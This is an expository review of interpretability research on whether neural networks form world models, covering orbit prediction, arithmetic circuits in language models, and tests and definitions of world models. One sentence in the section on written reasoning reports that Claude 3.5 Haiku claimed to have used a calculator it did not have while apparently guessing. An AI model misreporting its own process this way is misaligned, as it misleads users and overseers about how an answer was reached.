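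In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the original force test. They trained transformers of nearly the same size, again with 7,000 bins, but on only 100,000 orbits. They fine-tuned each network on 25 known forces per orbit and measured how well the predicted force directions matched the true ones, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 a right angle. Plain next-token training gave an average of 0.34 over 16 test orbits.

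The best of nine versions scored 0.54. It predicted each planet's movement relative to its star instead of its absolute position, and learned to predict how its own internal activity would change as the planet moved. It kept its advantage when the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, scoring 0.41 against 0.27. A score of 0.54 is equivalent to an error of about 57°, so even this version was far from applying Newton's law. These figures come from a single training run.

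Christou and colleagues also found that the network with the best force directions was not the best forecaster. On ordinary orbits, a version with an extra component that compared the two bodies' positions and movements had the lowest forecasting error. Its squared error was less than half that of the network with the best force directions.

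## Arithmetic in language models

The orbit experiments tested whether a network trained on planetary orbits had learned the law behind them. Arithmetic allows a similar test on language models trained on ordinary text, because the rules are simple and every answer is easy to check. Some researchers have found that these models contain a large collection of rough rules about ranges and digits, while others have found a compact procedure that adds numbers as if they were angles.

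### What there is to model

An arithmetic question such as "226 − 68 =" contains everything needed to answer it, so the model has to compute a function of the question rather than track a location or a board. "World model" can therefore only be meant in a weaker sense here, that the network's procedure is consistent with how numbers relate to each other. For example, 226 − 68 and 200 − 42 should lead to the same internal quantity, 158.

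This limits the comparison with taxis and board games. A single sum has no long history and no sequence of moves that a detour could disrupt. As with short walks on the line, a look-up table could also give every answer, since whole numbers from 0 to 300 allow only 90,601 questions for each operation.

### Rules about ranges, remainders and digits

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four language models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training in arithmetic, and all had to answer without writing out steps. The questions covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division, with numbers up to 300 and single-token answers. Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right.

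To find the components responsible, the researchers ran the model on a question such as "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's activity with its activity on another question, such as "21 + 17 =". If this makes 158 less probable and 38 more probable, the component helps determine the answer.

In experiments on the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where blocks of neurons in the later layers produced the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. Keeping this circuit and replacing everything else with average activity preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer. For each operation, 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough, or 3,200 in total.

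Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. Most of the patterns were of a few types:

- *Range*: the neuron is active when one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain interval.
- *Remainder*: it is active when a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as when the result of a subtraction is divisible by 8.
- *Digit pattern*: it is active when certain digits appear, such as a 5 in the tens place of the result.
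- *Identical numbers*: it is active when both numbers are the same, which in subtraction favours the answer 0.

For division, some neurons also favoured small sets of unrelated results.

To classify a neuron, the researchers compared the questions to which a rule applied with an equal number of questions on which the neuron was most active. If the two sets overlapped by at least 60%, they counted the neuron as following the rule. For neurons that favour particular answers, they also considered how much the neuron raised the score of the correct answer. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons followed at least one rule.

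The standard is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. A neuron with random activity would overlap by about 50% with "the first number is even", but only by about 10% with "the result ends in 8". A neuron also needed to match only one rule from a long list. The 91% figure therefore probably overstates how well the rules describe the neurons.

### How weak rules favour one answer

One neuron in the smaller Llama model is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68. The table combines this neuron's rule with three others of the types above, chosen for illustration. Each rule adds one point to every answer that satisfies it.

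| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 152 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules, although each rule alone also allows other numbers. Without the last rule, 158, 168 and 178 would tie. In the real network, many more neurons contribute, each raising some scores by a small amount.

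Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the questions it covered from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other questions. The model still answered most of the covered questions correctly, as one would expect if several rules support each answer. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to a question. Switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply lowered accuracy far less.

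The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the questions the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, and the neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly weaker.

The researchers also examined saved versions of Pythia from training step 23,000 to step 143,000, the end of training. The final set of rules built up gradually. Neurons that already had their final role accounted for 79% of the rules' contribution on average, and removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the rules were the main mechanism from early on. But they started with the first version that did arithmetic reasonably well, so earlier versions could have used a different mechanism. The finished Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions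 right, so its training may be a poor guide to how Llama learned arithmetic.

### Adding by rotation

The clearest example of a compact procedure comes from small transformers trained on nothing but modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that these networks add numbers by rotating around a circle. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the steps, which are easy to follow on a 12-hour clock:

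1. The network turns each number into a rotation. Eight hours is 240° and six hours is 180°.
2. It combines the rotations. The total is 420°, which is the same as 60°.
3. It compares the total with the rotation for every possible answer and gives the closest match the highest score. The match for 60° is 2.

The second step can use the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which gives the combined rotation from the coordinates of the separate ones.

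One circle is rarely enough to separate the right answer clearly from its neighbours. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the limit in these experiments was 113, so neighbouring numbers are only 3.2° apart. If the score is the cosine of the difference in angle, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. Suppose the network adds a second circle, where the angle between neighbouring numbers is 40 times as large. The right answer then scores 2 in total and its neighbours score 0.39. But a number three away from the right answer still scores 1.91, so further circles help.

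Much like the rules in the subtraction table, each of these circles leaves many answers open, and their scores add together. Unlike those rules, the circles get all their scores from a single formula.

Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases, in which the network memorizes its examples, develops the rotation procedure, and then loses the memorized answers. Beckmann and Queloz report that the network generalized to new sums only after about 10,000 passes through the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes a different solution to the same task, which researchers call the "pizza" algorithm, and notes that one network can contain several algorithms at once.

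### A helix of numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar procedure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answered correctly 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time, respectively.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that a model's activity for a number fits a helix. One part of the activity grows steadily with the number, while other parts go around circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so 7, 17 and 27 fall at the same point on the circle with period 10.

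The circles make up for the imprecision of a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line closely to GPT-J's activity for the numbers 0 to 99 (R² = 0.997). But adding numbers along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

To check that the models use the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and then restored only the part of the original number's activity described by the helix. In GPT-J, this recovered 7.2 points of the right answer's advantage, compared with 8.3 for restoring all the activity and 6.1 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. They also found that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an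 answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the central step, which combines two helices into one. They suspect this step uses the trigonometric identity above. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B, and they think that model probably uses a modified algorithm. The evidence that models represent numbers as a helix is therefore stronger than the evidence that every model adds by rotating it.

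When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Missed carries could explain the low answers, but these errors were not significantly more common in sums that required a carry. A strong circle with period 10 would explain the errors, because answers 10 apart share a point on it. But rules about the last digit predict the same errors, so this pattern doesn't favour either account.

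### Approximate size and last digit

Anthropic described a third version in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, its 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) summarizes it as one pathway that processes numbers coarsely and another that processes them precisely. ht0324's review of the Anthropic study gives an example of the precise processing, a pattern of activity that appears when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and that favours answers ending in 5.

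For 36 + 59, such a pathway leaves 85, 95 and 105 among the possible answers. Any estimate between 90 and 100 then selects 95, and the model doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1.

This account is compatible with both of the others. The coarse pathway could consist of range rules or the slowly changing parts of a helix, and the precise pathway could consist of digit rules or a circle with period 10.

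### Months, weekdays and hours

The strongest evidence for a shared procedure comes from questions like "What month is six months after August?" *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Although language models represent the months in a circle, the model does not answer by moving six places around it.

They showed this by copying activity from one question into another. When they copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. Copies from months to sums never produced a month, and they produced the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high as correct.

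The addition takes place largely in layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 important neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, whether the question is about months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off the rest of the layer's neurons cut it only to 86%. Switching off just the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected if those neurons distinguish odd from even.

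These experiments left the other layers intact, so the 28 neurons are not the whole mechanism. Editing the circles directly changed the model's answers only when the researchers made the signals ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that the model also uses other information.

The conversion back to a month is much less reliable than the addition:

| Type of question | Accuracy when the sum stays within the cycle | Accuracy when it goes past the end |
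|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

When the model gave the wrong month, its internal sum was often still right. Copying the model's activity from these questions into an ordinary addition problem produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

Of the subjects in this research, the calendar most resembles the worlds of the earlier sections, because it has twelve states and different questions can lead to the same one. "Six months after August" and "one month after January" both lead to February, but in layer 18 the model represents the first as 14 and the second as 2. A later step has to merge them, and it often fails. So the model adds well but treats the calendar inconsistently, even though it represents the individual months in a circle.

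### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues tested whether the neurons behind the rules depend on how a question is written. In July 2026 they gave three small Llama models the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied greatly with the format. The model with 8 billion weights got 75.4% of multiplications right in symbols, 65.3% in words and 96.9% in code.

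For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance once the shared set was large enough. Removing the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

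Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one. This fixed more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. This is plausible, but the repair is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because by the later layers the activity from the successful attempt already contains the right answer, and copying it may just supply that answer.

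It is also less clear that the neurons follow the same rules in each format. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same categories in all three formats, although the categories overlapped considerably.

### One mechanism or several?

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe what the neurons do. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 8 follows a digit rule, but its activity can also be described as a wave with a period of 10. Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of waves and straight lines, the model kept about 75% of the performance those neurons provide.

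The two accounts may also describe different stages of the computation. A neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if it receives information about both numbers, and possibly about their sum or difference. In Naganna and colleagues' data on addition, far more of the shared neurons matched rules about the result than rules about the numbers in the question. Many of these neurons may therefore be turning a completed sum into an answer. If so, "bag of heuristics" describes how the model produces the token for 158 better than how it calculates 158. This is a conjecture, but it fits the evidence that GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B build a representation of the sum in their middle layers.

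Some differences remain. A neuron that responds to results divisible by 8 does not obviously fit a system with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. The evidence for a compact procedure mostly concerns addition, and the helix explained less than a standard statistical summary when GPT-J divided by 5 or multiplied by 1.5. A model could therefore add with a compact procedure and multiply with a looser collection of rules.

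*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that language models generally work through many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, often with none of them indispensable. The modest effect of removing one rule at a time is consistent with this view. Addition in Llama 3.1 8B fits it less well, because removing 28 neurons destroys most of the model's ability to add.

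If a short formula turns out to generate most of the rules, we could fairly call them an "algorithm". The same applies to the move rules in the Othello network. Three kinds of evidence could help settle this.

To test whether the two mechanisms share parts, researchers could apply both methods to one model, switch off the neurons that form the sum, and check whether the neurons with rules about the result keep their patterns. If they lose them, they depend on the sum; otherwise, the model has a separate way to calculate. Researchers can't determine this by comparing the published lists of neurons, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have different weights.

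**Longer numbers.** The studies of rules and circles used numbers small enough to be single tokens. The column method taught in school works for numbers of any length, but range rules up to 1,000 and circles with periods up to 100 don't. The answers that were exactly 100 too high in the experiment with months may be a sign of this limit. Poor performance on longer numbers would therefore be evidence against the column method, but it wouldn't show whether the model uses rules or circles. Checking whether a model reuses the same neurons for each group of digits would be more informative. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models which split numbers into single digits may work differently.

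A good account should predict which sums a model gets wrong, and how. The compact account has done this better so far, at least for addition. Removing the neurons with period 2 made the model confuse odd and even answers, as it predicted, whereas the number of rules that apply to a question did not predict whether the model would answer it correctly.

Errors can also arise after a model has worked out much of the answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it added three-digit numbers. The model got half the questions in their dataset wrong, but the probes identified the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. A probe might do part of the calculation itself, so Sun and colleagues conclude only that the model contains partial, noisy information about the right answer.

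### Arithmetic with written reasoning

The error rates above come from small or older models that had to answer in a single step, so they don't show what current models can do. GPT-4o already added two ten-digit numbers correctly 96.3% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 46.0%, according to *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024). Today's leading models can easily add three-digit numbers, and they solve research-level mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning before they answer.

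A model that writes out its steps can add one column at a time, write down the carry and use it in the next step, so it never has to produce a long answer all at once. Each step still requires a small calculation inside the network, which seems to involve the same internal signals. Sun and colleagues' probes, trained on bare sums, also detected errors in the written steps of word problems with more than 80% accuracy. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones and made no correct ones wrong.

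The steps a language model writes don't always match the calculation inside the network. Anthropic's researchers give examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it worked from the square root of 64, as its written reasoning indicated. For the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and its internal activity suggested that it was guessing.

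## Where the tests of a world model disagree

Llama 3.1 8B can represent the correct sum internally and still name the wrong month, much as the Manhattan model can have a good map and still make an illegal turn. Other models show the opposite combination, or one that is harder to classify. The table compares the main cases. Where it gives two scores for extrapolation, one measures whether the model treats histories that lead to the same state alike, and the other measures whether it distinguishes different states.

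| Case | Training data | Measured competence | Test failed | State readable inside? | Shown to be used? | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker on a line | Random walks | Top move always legal | Extrapolation: 0.48 and 0.68 | Not tested | Not tested | A recurrent design (LSTM): 0.78 and 0.92 |
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 2.9 million routes | 99% of routes valid | Compression: 0.10; detours | By a trained probe, 92% | Barely: 20.5% of edits along the probe's directions worked | Other objectives, slightly |
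| Manhattan, random walks | 91 million routes | 99% of routes valid | Compression: 0.50 | Yes, 99.7% | Yes: 93% of edits worked | Longer training; next-latent prediction |
| Othello, championship games | 112,000 games | Top move legal 95% of the time | Compression: 0.00; detours | About 91% of squares | Edits gave poor results | Random games, and far more of them |
| Othello, random games | 20 million games | Top move legal 99.99% of the time | Extrapolation, in a similar model: 0.70 and 0.62 | Yes, 99.6% of squares | Yes | More games |
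| Chess, human games | 16 million games | 99.85% of moves legal | Illegal-move opponent succeeded in 39% of games | 91.8% of occupied squares | Yes in Karvonen's smaller model; not tested in this one | Training with a probe, slightly: 35% |
| Orbits | 10 million solar systems | R² above 0.9999 | Extrapolation to forces | Force partly, in a repeat | Not tested | Predicting relative movement and future internal activity |
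| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary text | 98% of two-number sums up to 99 + 99 | Months past December: 55% right | Yes, the sum | Yes | No comparison |

All eight models do well at their usual task, so accuracy on that task hardly distinguishes them. The other results disagree because researchers measured three different things: whether a model's outputs are consistent, how it extrapolates after a little more training, and whether its internal activity contains a state that it uses.

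### Consistent outputs

A model that passes the compression, distinction and detour tests produces outputs that fit the true rules, at least for the sampled histories. The tests do not show how it produces them. The Othello model trained on random games scores 0.98 or more even though it contains some false rules, and a large enough look-up table would score 1.00. How the model works does not matter to someone who only wants legal moves in ordinary games, but it matters for predicting what the model will do in other situations.

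A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one, since a single illegal move refutes soundness. Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to finite automata as the main limitation of their tests. Balogh and Jelasity point out that their method also covers worlds too complex for a finite automaton (the textbook example is brackets nested to any depth).

A model can make an illegal turn because its map is wrong or because it uses a correct map badly, and we can't tell which from its outputs alone. When Beckmann and colleagues moved the goal further away, the compression score fell as illegal moves rose (a correlation of −0.957), so the score mostly reflected how hard the rest of the ride was.

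Fewer illegal moves are poor evidence of a better internal map, because output tests and internal tests can rank two models in opposite orders. The small random-walk model of Manhattan makes illegal moves on fewer rides than the large one, but position edits work reliably at more intersections in the large one.

### Extrapolation after fine-tuning

The inductive bias probe rests on the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, this theorem states that no learning method beats another on average if the data could follow any pattern whatsoever. Every method must favour some patterns, and Vafa and colleagues test whether a network favours those that depend on the true state. In their training sets, each label has the form

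*y* = *g*(φ(*x*))

where φ(*x*) is the state that history *x* leads to and *g* is a function from a set the tester considers admissible.

A network that passes a fine-tuning test will probably learn new tasks about the same world from few examples, which the other two kinds of test don't measure directly. A network that fails doesn't use the world state being tested for to generalize under that training procedure, but it may still have contained that state before fine-tuning, as the frozen orbit network suggests. Passing can also mislead, because fine-tuning may create the skill instead of revealing it.

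The result also depends on how the tester describes the world. In a world with finitely many states, *g* can be any function, so the description affects the result only by determining which histories share a state. It makes no difference whether a network records Othello discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". This is an advantage over linear probes, which gave very different results for the two descriptions.

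The advantage disappears with orbits because their states vary continuously, so the researchers had to decide which functions to allow. They chose linear functions of Newton's variables, which puts a network that stores ellipses at a disadvantage.

### Reading and editing internal activity

A successful probe proves only that the information is present in the model. For example, Beckmann and colleagues could predict the latitude and longitude of intersections from the Manhattan model's internal directions with an R² of 0.988, much better than on an untrained network. They didn't show that the model uses these coordinates. It may use them to work out the direction of the goal, but it could make legal turns without them.

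If editing a model's internal activity to represent a different state changes the output to match, that is much stronger evidence. It shows that the edited activity helps control the output in the situations tested, but not that this control is reliable in harder ones. The Manhattan model can therefore pass this test and still fail the compression test.

A failed probe or edit is only weak evidence that a network has no usable board. The probe may test for the wrong description of the state, as the early Othello probes did. An edit at one layer may come too late in the network to matter, or later layers may undo it.

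### Three attempts at a definition

Li and colleagues turn the practice of probing into a definition. They split the network at some layer, so that one part, *f*₁, turns the input into internal activity and the rest, *f*₂, turns that activity into the output. The layer contains a world model if

*g*(*f*₁(*x*)) = φ(*w*)

where *w* is the situation in the world, *x* is the input it produces, and φ is a simple description of the situation, such as the position of the discs. The function *g*, which reads the description from the activity, must also be simple. In practice the two sides need only match approximately.

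This would admit many trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can recover it from the input, and *emergent* if no equally simple function can recover it from the output. It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if it determines all of it. A *local* world model works only for some situations, and they suspect a general-purpose system can have at best a local one.

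These conditions exclude some plausible examples. In a game-playing network, the set of legal next moves isn't emergent, because the output probabilities already show it. Only distinctions between states with the same legal moves could be emergent. For orbits, the relevant result is Takens's theorem, which Li and colleagues discuss. It implies that 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are normally enough to reconstruct a system with *n* dimensions. A list of past positions may therefore already contain the whole state, so finding the state inside the network shows little. The force is a better candidate, since a linear probe recovers it much more accurately from the network than from the raw positions.

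The definition leaves out actions, so the Manhattan model could satisfy it by locating the taxi, even if it had no information about where any street leads.

Philosophers have approached the problem through *structural correspondence*, a pairing of internal items with external ones in which relations among the internal items mirror those among the external ones. Such pairings are easy to find, and Nicholas Shea argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that a correspondence can help determine what a representation is about only if the system uses it.

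Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides this requirement into two parts. First, later processing must respond to the internal relations. The colours of neurons fail this test even if they happen to mirror something in the world, because the brain doesn't process information by responding to them. Second, the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the world. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids, but the frog's success wouldn't depend on that match.

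Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the Manhattan model meets both Shea's and Williams's criteria, and cite their position edits as evidence. Those edits replace one intersection with another, so they mainly show that the model responds to individual places, whereas Williams stresses the relations between places. The steering test comes closer to testing for those relations because it combines a place with a move, but its prompt is artificial. The model therefore probably uses the street layout, but this is less well established than its response to individual places.

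Williams also warns that a match with one structure may be a by-product of a match with another. For example, an elliptical orbit and the force along it carry much the same information, so a network that used only ellipses could appear to represent forces. On Williams's account, success depends on what training reinforced, here accurate positions, so the network would represent forces only if its accuracy depended on them. Nobody has tested this by editing the forces the network encodes.

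Beckmann and Queloz prefer the term "understanding" and distinguish three levels of it. *Conceptual* understanding means having one internal feature for a thing that appears under many descriptions. *State-of-the-world* understanding means connecting such features into facts and tracking changes. *Principled* understanding means having a compact procedure that accounts for many facts. The random-walk model of Manhattan arguably has the first two, and the small networks that add by rotation arguably have the third.

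In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann require a model to have sound mechanisms that it uses reliably and that control its output. This proposal is the most useful for diagnosing failures. By this standard, the Manhattan model has a largely sound map but doesn't use it reliably, while the chess model trained on human games represents the board in its last layer, but that representation doesn't control its output. The drawback is that researchers need access to the network and a good idea of what a sound mechanism would look like.

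### Representations that models don't use

Language models can also form a representation while reading a prompt and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call such representations *inert*. They gave four open models long walks through a hidden grid or line, written as sequences of arbitrary location names such as "city" and "wing". As a walk went on, the models' internal vectors generally came to mirror the layout, with neighbouring locations closer together.

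The models reliably continued a walk with a valid location. But they often failed when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, although their vectors reflected the layout about equally well in both cases.

In a second task, the prompt gave the walk, then examples of a rule such as "move two squares down", and then a new location to apply the rule to. The open models reached only about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates of every location, so difficulty with the rule can't fully explain the failures.

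The vectors for the same names matched the grid less well in the examples than during the walk. The models seem to have partly lost the layout by the time they needed it, so "inert" may not be quite the right word. Continuing a walk is also weak evidence that a model uses the layout, because the model can repeat a name that followed the current one earlier.

Lepori and colleagues also tested reasoning models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, which newer models have since replaced. Some did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so their main difficulty was probably working out the layout from the walk. The experiment changed no weights, so fine-tuning can't have erased what the models had learned.

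### Is proof by intervention circular?

Richens and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a common way of showing that a network has a world model risks assuming the conclusion. Researchers often infer a world model because the network's behaviour changes appropriately when they edit its representation of the world. But the 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that a system that behaves well enough under interventions must already have a causal world model.

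That would be a serious problem if researchers assumed the consistency, but in these studies they measure it, and it is often missing. Position edits usually worked in the large random-walk model but rarely in the shortest-path model, and Karvonen's chess edits had almost no effect in the last layer. The theorem also concerns changes to the environment, whereas these edits change the network's activity, so a successful edit doesn't imply that the taxi model would still work if the streets changed.

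A lesser concern is that researchers choose which state to look for and then search for the edit that works best. On 200 Manhattan scenes, the success rate ranged from 49% to 93% depending on the strength of the edit. The random-direction control and the larger run of 24,877 scenes make it unlikely that this search produced the effect, but another description of the state might have worked just as well.

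Richens and colleagues recover the world model from an agent's choices, so they don't have to choose a layer or a probe. Like the other output tests, their method can underestimate what an agent knows about its environment if the agent plans badly. They acknowledge this limitation and say that a probe might succeed in such cases.

### Varied training and its limits

In the output tests, models trained on varied situations are usually the most coherent. Random walks worked better than shortest paths in Manhattan, random games better than championship games in Othello, and random action sequences generally better than near-optimal plans in Blocksworld. However, the varied datasets for Manhattan and Othello were also much larger, so size may explain part of the difference.

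Several networks also tend to group states with the same legal next moves, probably because of the training objective. When games consist of random legal moves, the best prediction gives each legal move equal probability, so separating two states that allow the same moves doesn't improve the prediction of the next move. It can still improve later predictions, because they draw on earlier internal activity. This may be how the Manhattan model learned to separate intersections that it had first grouped by their exits. Next-latent prediction encourages these distinctions more directly.

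Chess doesn't fit the pattern, since more varied training games didn't always lead to fewer failures. The model trained on 16 million human games failed less often against most opponents than the one trained on 10 million random games. The difference in quantity can't fully explain this. When each model was trained on 500,000 games, the one trained on random games failed in 95% of games against the random opponent, compared with 82% for the one trained on high-quality games. Against the friendly opponent, however, the model trained on random games failed less often (42% compared with 51%). These figures include false endings and games of different lengths, so they don't show that models learn the rules better from expert games.

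The extrapolation results weaken the pattern further. The walker's training data covered its whole world, but the transformer still extrapolated poorly. The orbit model was trained on ten million different solar systems and didn't apply Newton's law either. A shorter history, rather than more varied data, made forces easier to read in the networks that Liu and colleagues trained.

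## Do these cases refute the claim that competence requires a world model?

The claim that every system with a certain competence contains a world model has only one kind of counterexample: a system that has the competence and lacks the model. A system that lacks both leaves the claim untouched. Much therefore depends on which competence the claim is about, and three different claims are in play:

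- The *prediction claim*: good prediction implies a world model.
- The *recovery claim*: success across many goals or disturbances implies that someone could recover a world model from the system's behaviour.
- The *use claim*: such success implies an internal world model that the system uses.

The claim that good prediction requires a coherent world model is false unless "good" means perfect. The Connect-4 player that ignores the board is a constructed counterexample, and the taxi model shows that the same failure can arise in training, in its case on shortest paths. Vafa and colleagues refute this claim when they conclude that generative models can do impressive things with incoherent world models.

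"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" also argues that incoherence makes the models fragile when the task changes slightly. This is close to the contrapositive of the recovery claim. If broad success requires a coherent model, then a system without one must fail on some tasks, and the detour test found such failures. The results are therefore more compatible with the theorems about competent agents than they first appear.

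| Case | Claim it mainly bears on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Walker on a line | Prediction | Its top move is always legal, but it extrapolates poorly by position |
| Manhattan, shortest paths | Prediction | It gives nearly perfect directions with a weak internal map |
| Manhattan, random walks | Recovery and use | It copes with many detours and uses a good map, but its outputs are inconsistent |
| Othello, championship games | Prediction | Its top move is usually legal, but its outputs are incoherent |
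| Othello, random games | Recovery and use | It copes with detours, and its outputs follow an internal board |
| Chess, human games | Recovery and use | Similar models use a board, but a hostile opponent can often induce errors |
| Orbits | Prediction | It forecasts well without applying Newton's law, though it may represent ellipses |
| Arithmetic | Use | The network uses an internal sum, but the task has no detours or varied goals |

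The Othello model trained on random games fits both the recovery claim and the use claim, but one supporting case can't show that a world model is necessary. The network computes the board with many local rules, which doesn't count against the use claim because edits to its board representation show that it uses the board. A counterexample would have to be a system that copes with disturbances, and of these cases the taxi model trained on random walks is the most promising candidate.

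### Many goals are not always enough

An example that neither side seems to have used shows that the recovery claim is too loose as it stands. A driver on a one-way ring road with 12 named corners can see the name of the current corner and can either drive on or wait. A driver who always drives on will eventually reach any destination from any corner, however often someone forces a wait. But this behaviour is the same for all 39,916,800 possible orders of the corners, so nobody could recover the map from it.

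Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues escapes this example because it requires success at another kind of goal. One such goal gives the driver two options:

- Start by driving on. Later, drive on from the library and arrive anywhere except the church.
- Start by waiting. Later, drive on from the library and arrive at the church.

Only one option can succeed, and the driver's first action commits the driver to one of them. To have any chance of success, an agent must choose based on whether the church comes after the library. The theorem therefore depends less on the number of goals than on whether they force the agent to act on a prediction about which places lead to which.

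### Brooks and intelligence without representation

The ring-road driver is a very simple case of the approach Rodney Brooks defended in 1991. He built mobile robots from layers of behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, wandering and heading for distant places. Each layer connected sensing to action fairly directly, with no central map. A robot that can look at the world has less need of a stored copy of it, which may be out of date.

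A later history of that work, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's complaint that traditional AI expected an agent's representation to correspond one-to-one with the world. Brooks did allow for partial models of whatever a particular behaviour needed, though he remarked that critics often took the 1991 paper to advocate no representation at all.

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks. They say there is "no model-free path to general agents", and that this removes a key motivation for building agents without explicit models. The theorem supports this only if "model" means information an outsider could recover.

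A taxi could navigate Manhattan using satellite positioning and a table of the best next turn for every pair of location and destination. The table would have about 21 million entries and, at three bits per turn, fit in 8 megabytes. The taxi could recover from any detour by looking up its new location. A much larger table could also cover the theorem's either-or goals, which would let anyone who queried it work out the streets, but the taxi would still never consult a street map. Brooks could therefore be right to reject the use claim even though Richens and colleagues have proved a version of the recovery claim.

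The taxi transformers are poor evidence for Brooks's idea that the world can serve as its own model, because that requires observing the world. The transformers receive the origin, the destination and the turns so far, but can't observe where they are.

### Does Manhattan fit the theorem?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the taxi results with Theorem 1. Vafa and colleagues published before the theorem existed, and Beckmann and colleagues don't cite it. The comparison has to start with the environment, because the theorem covers only environments that meet certain conditions.

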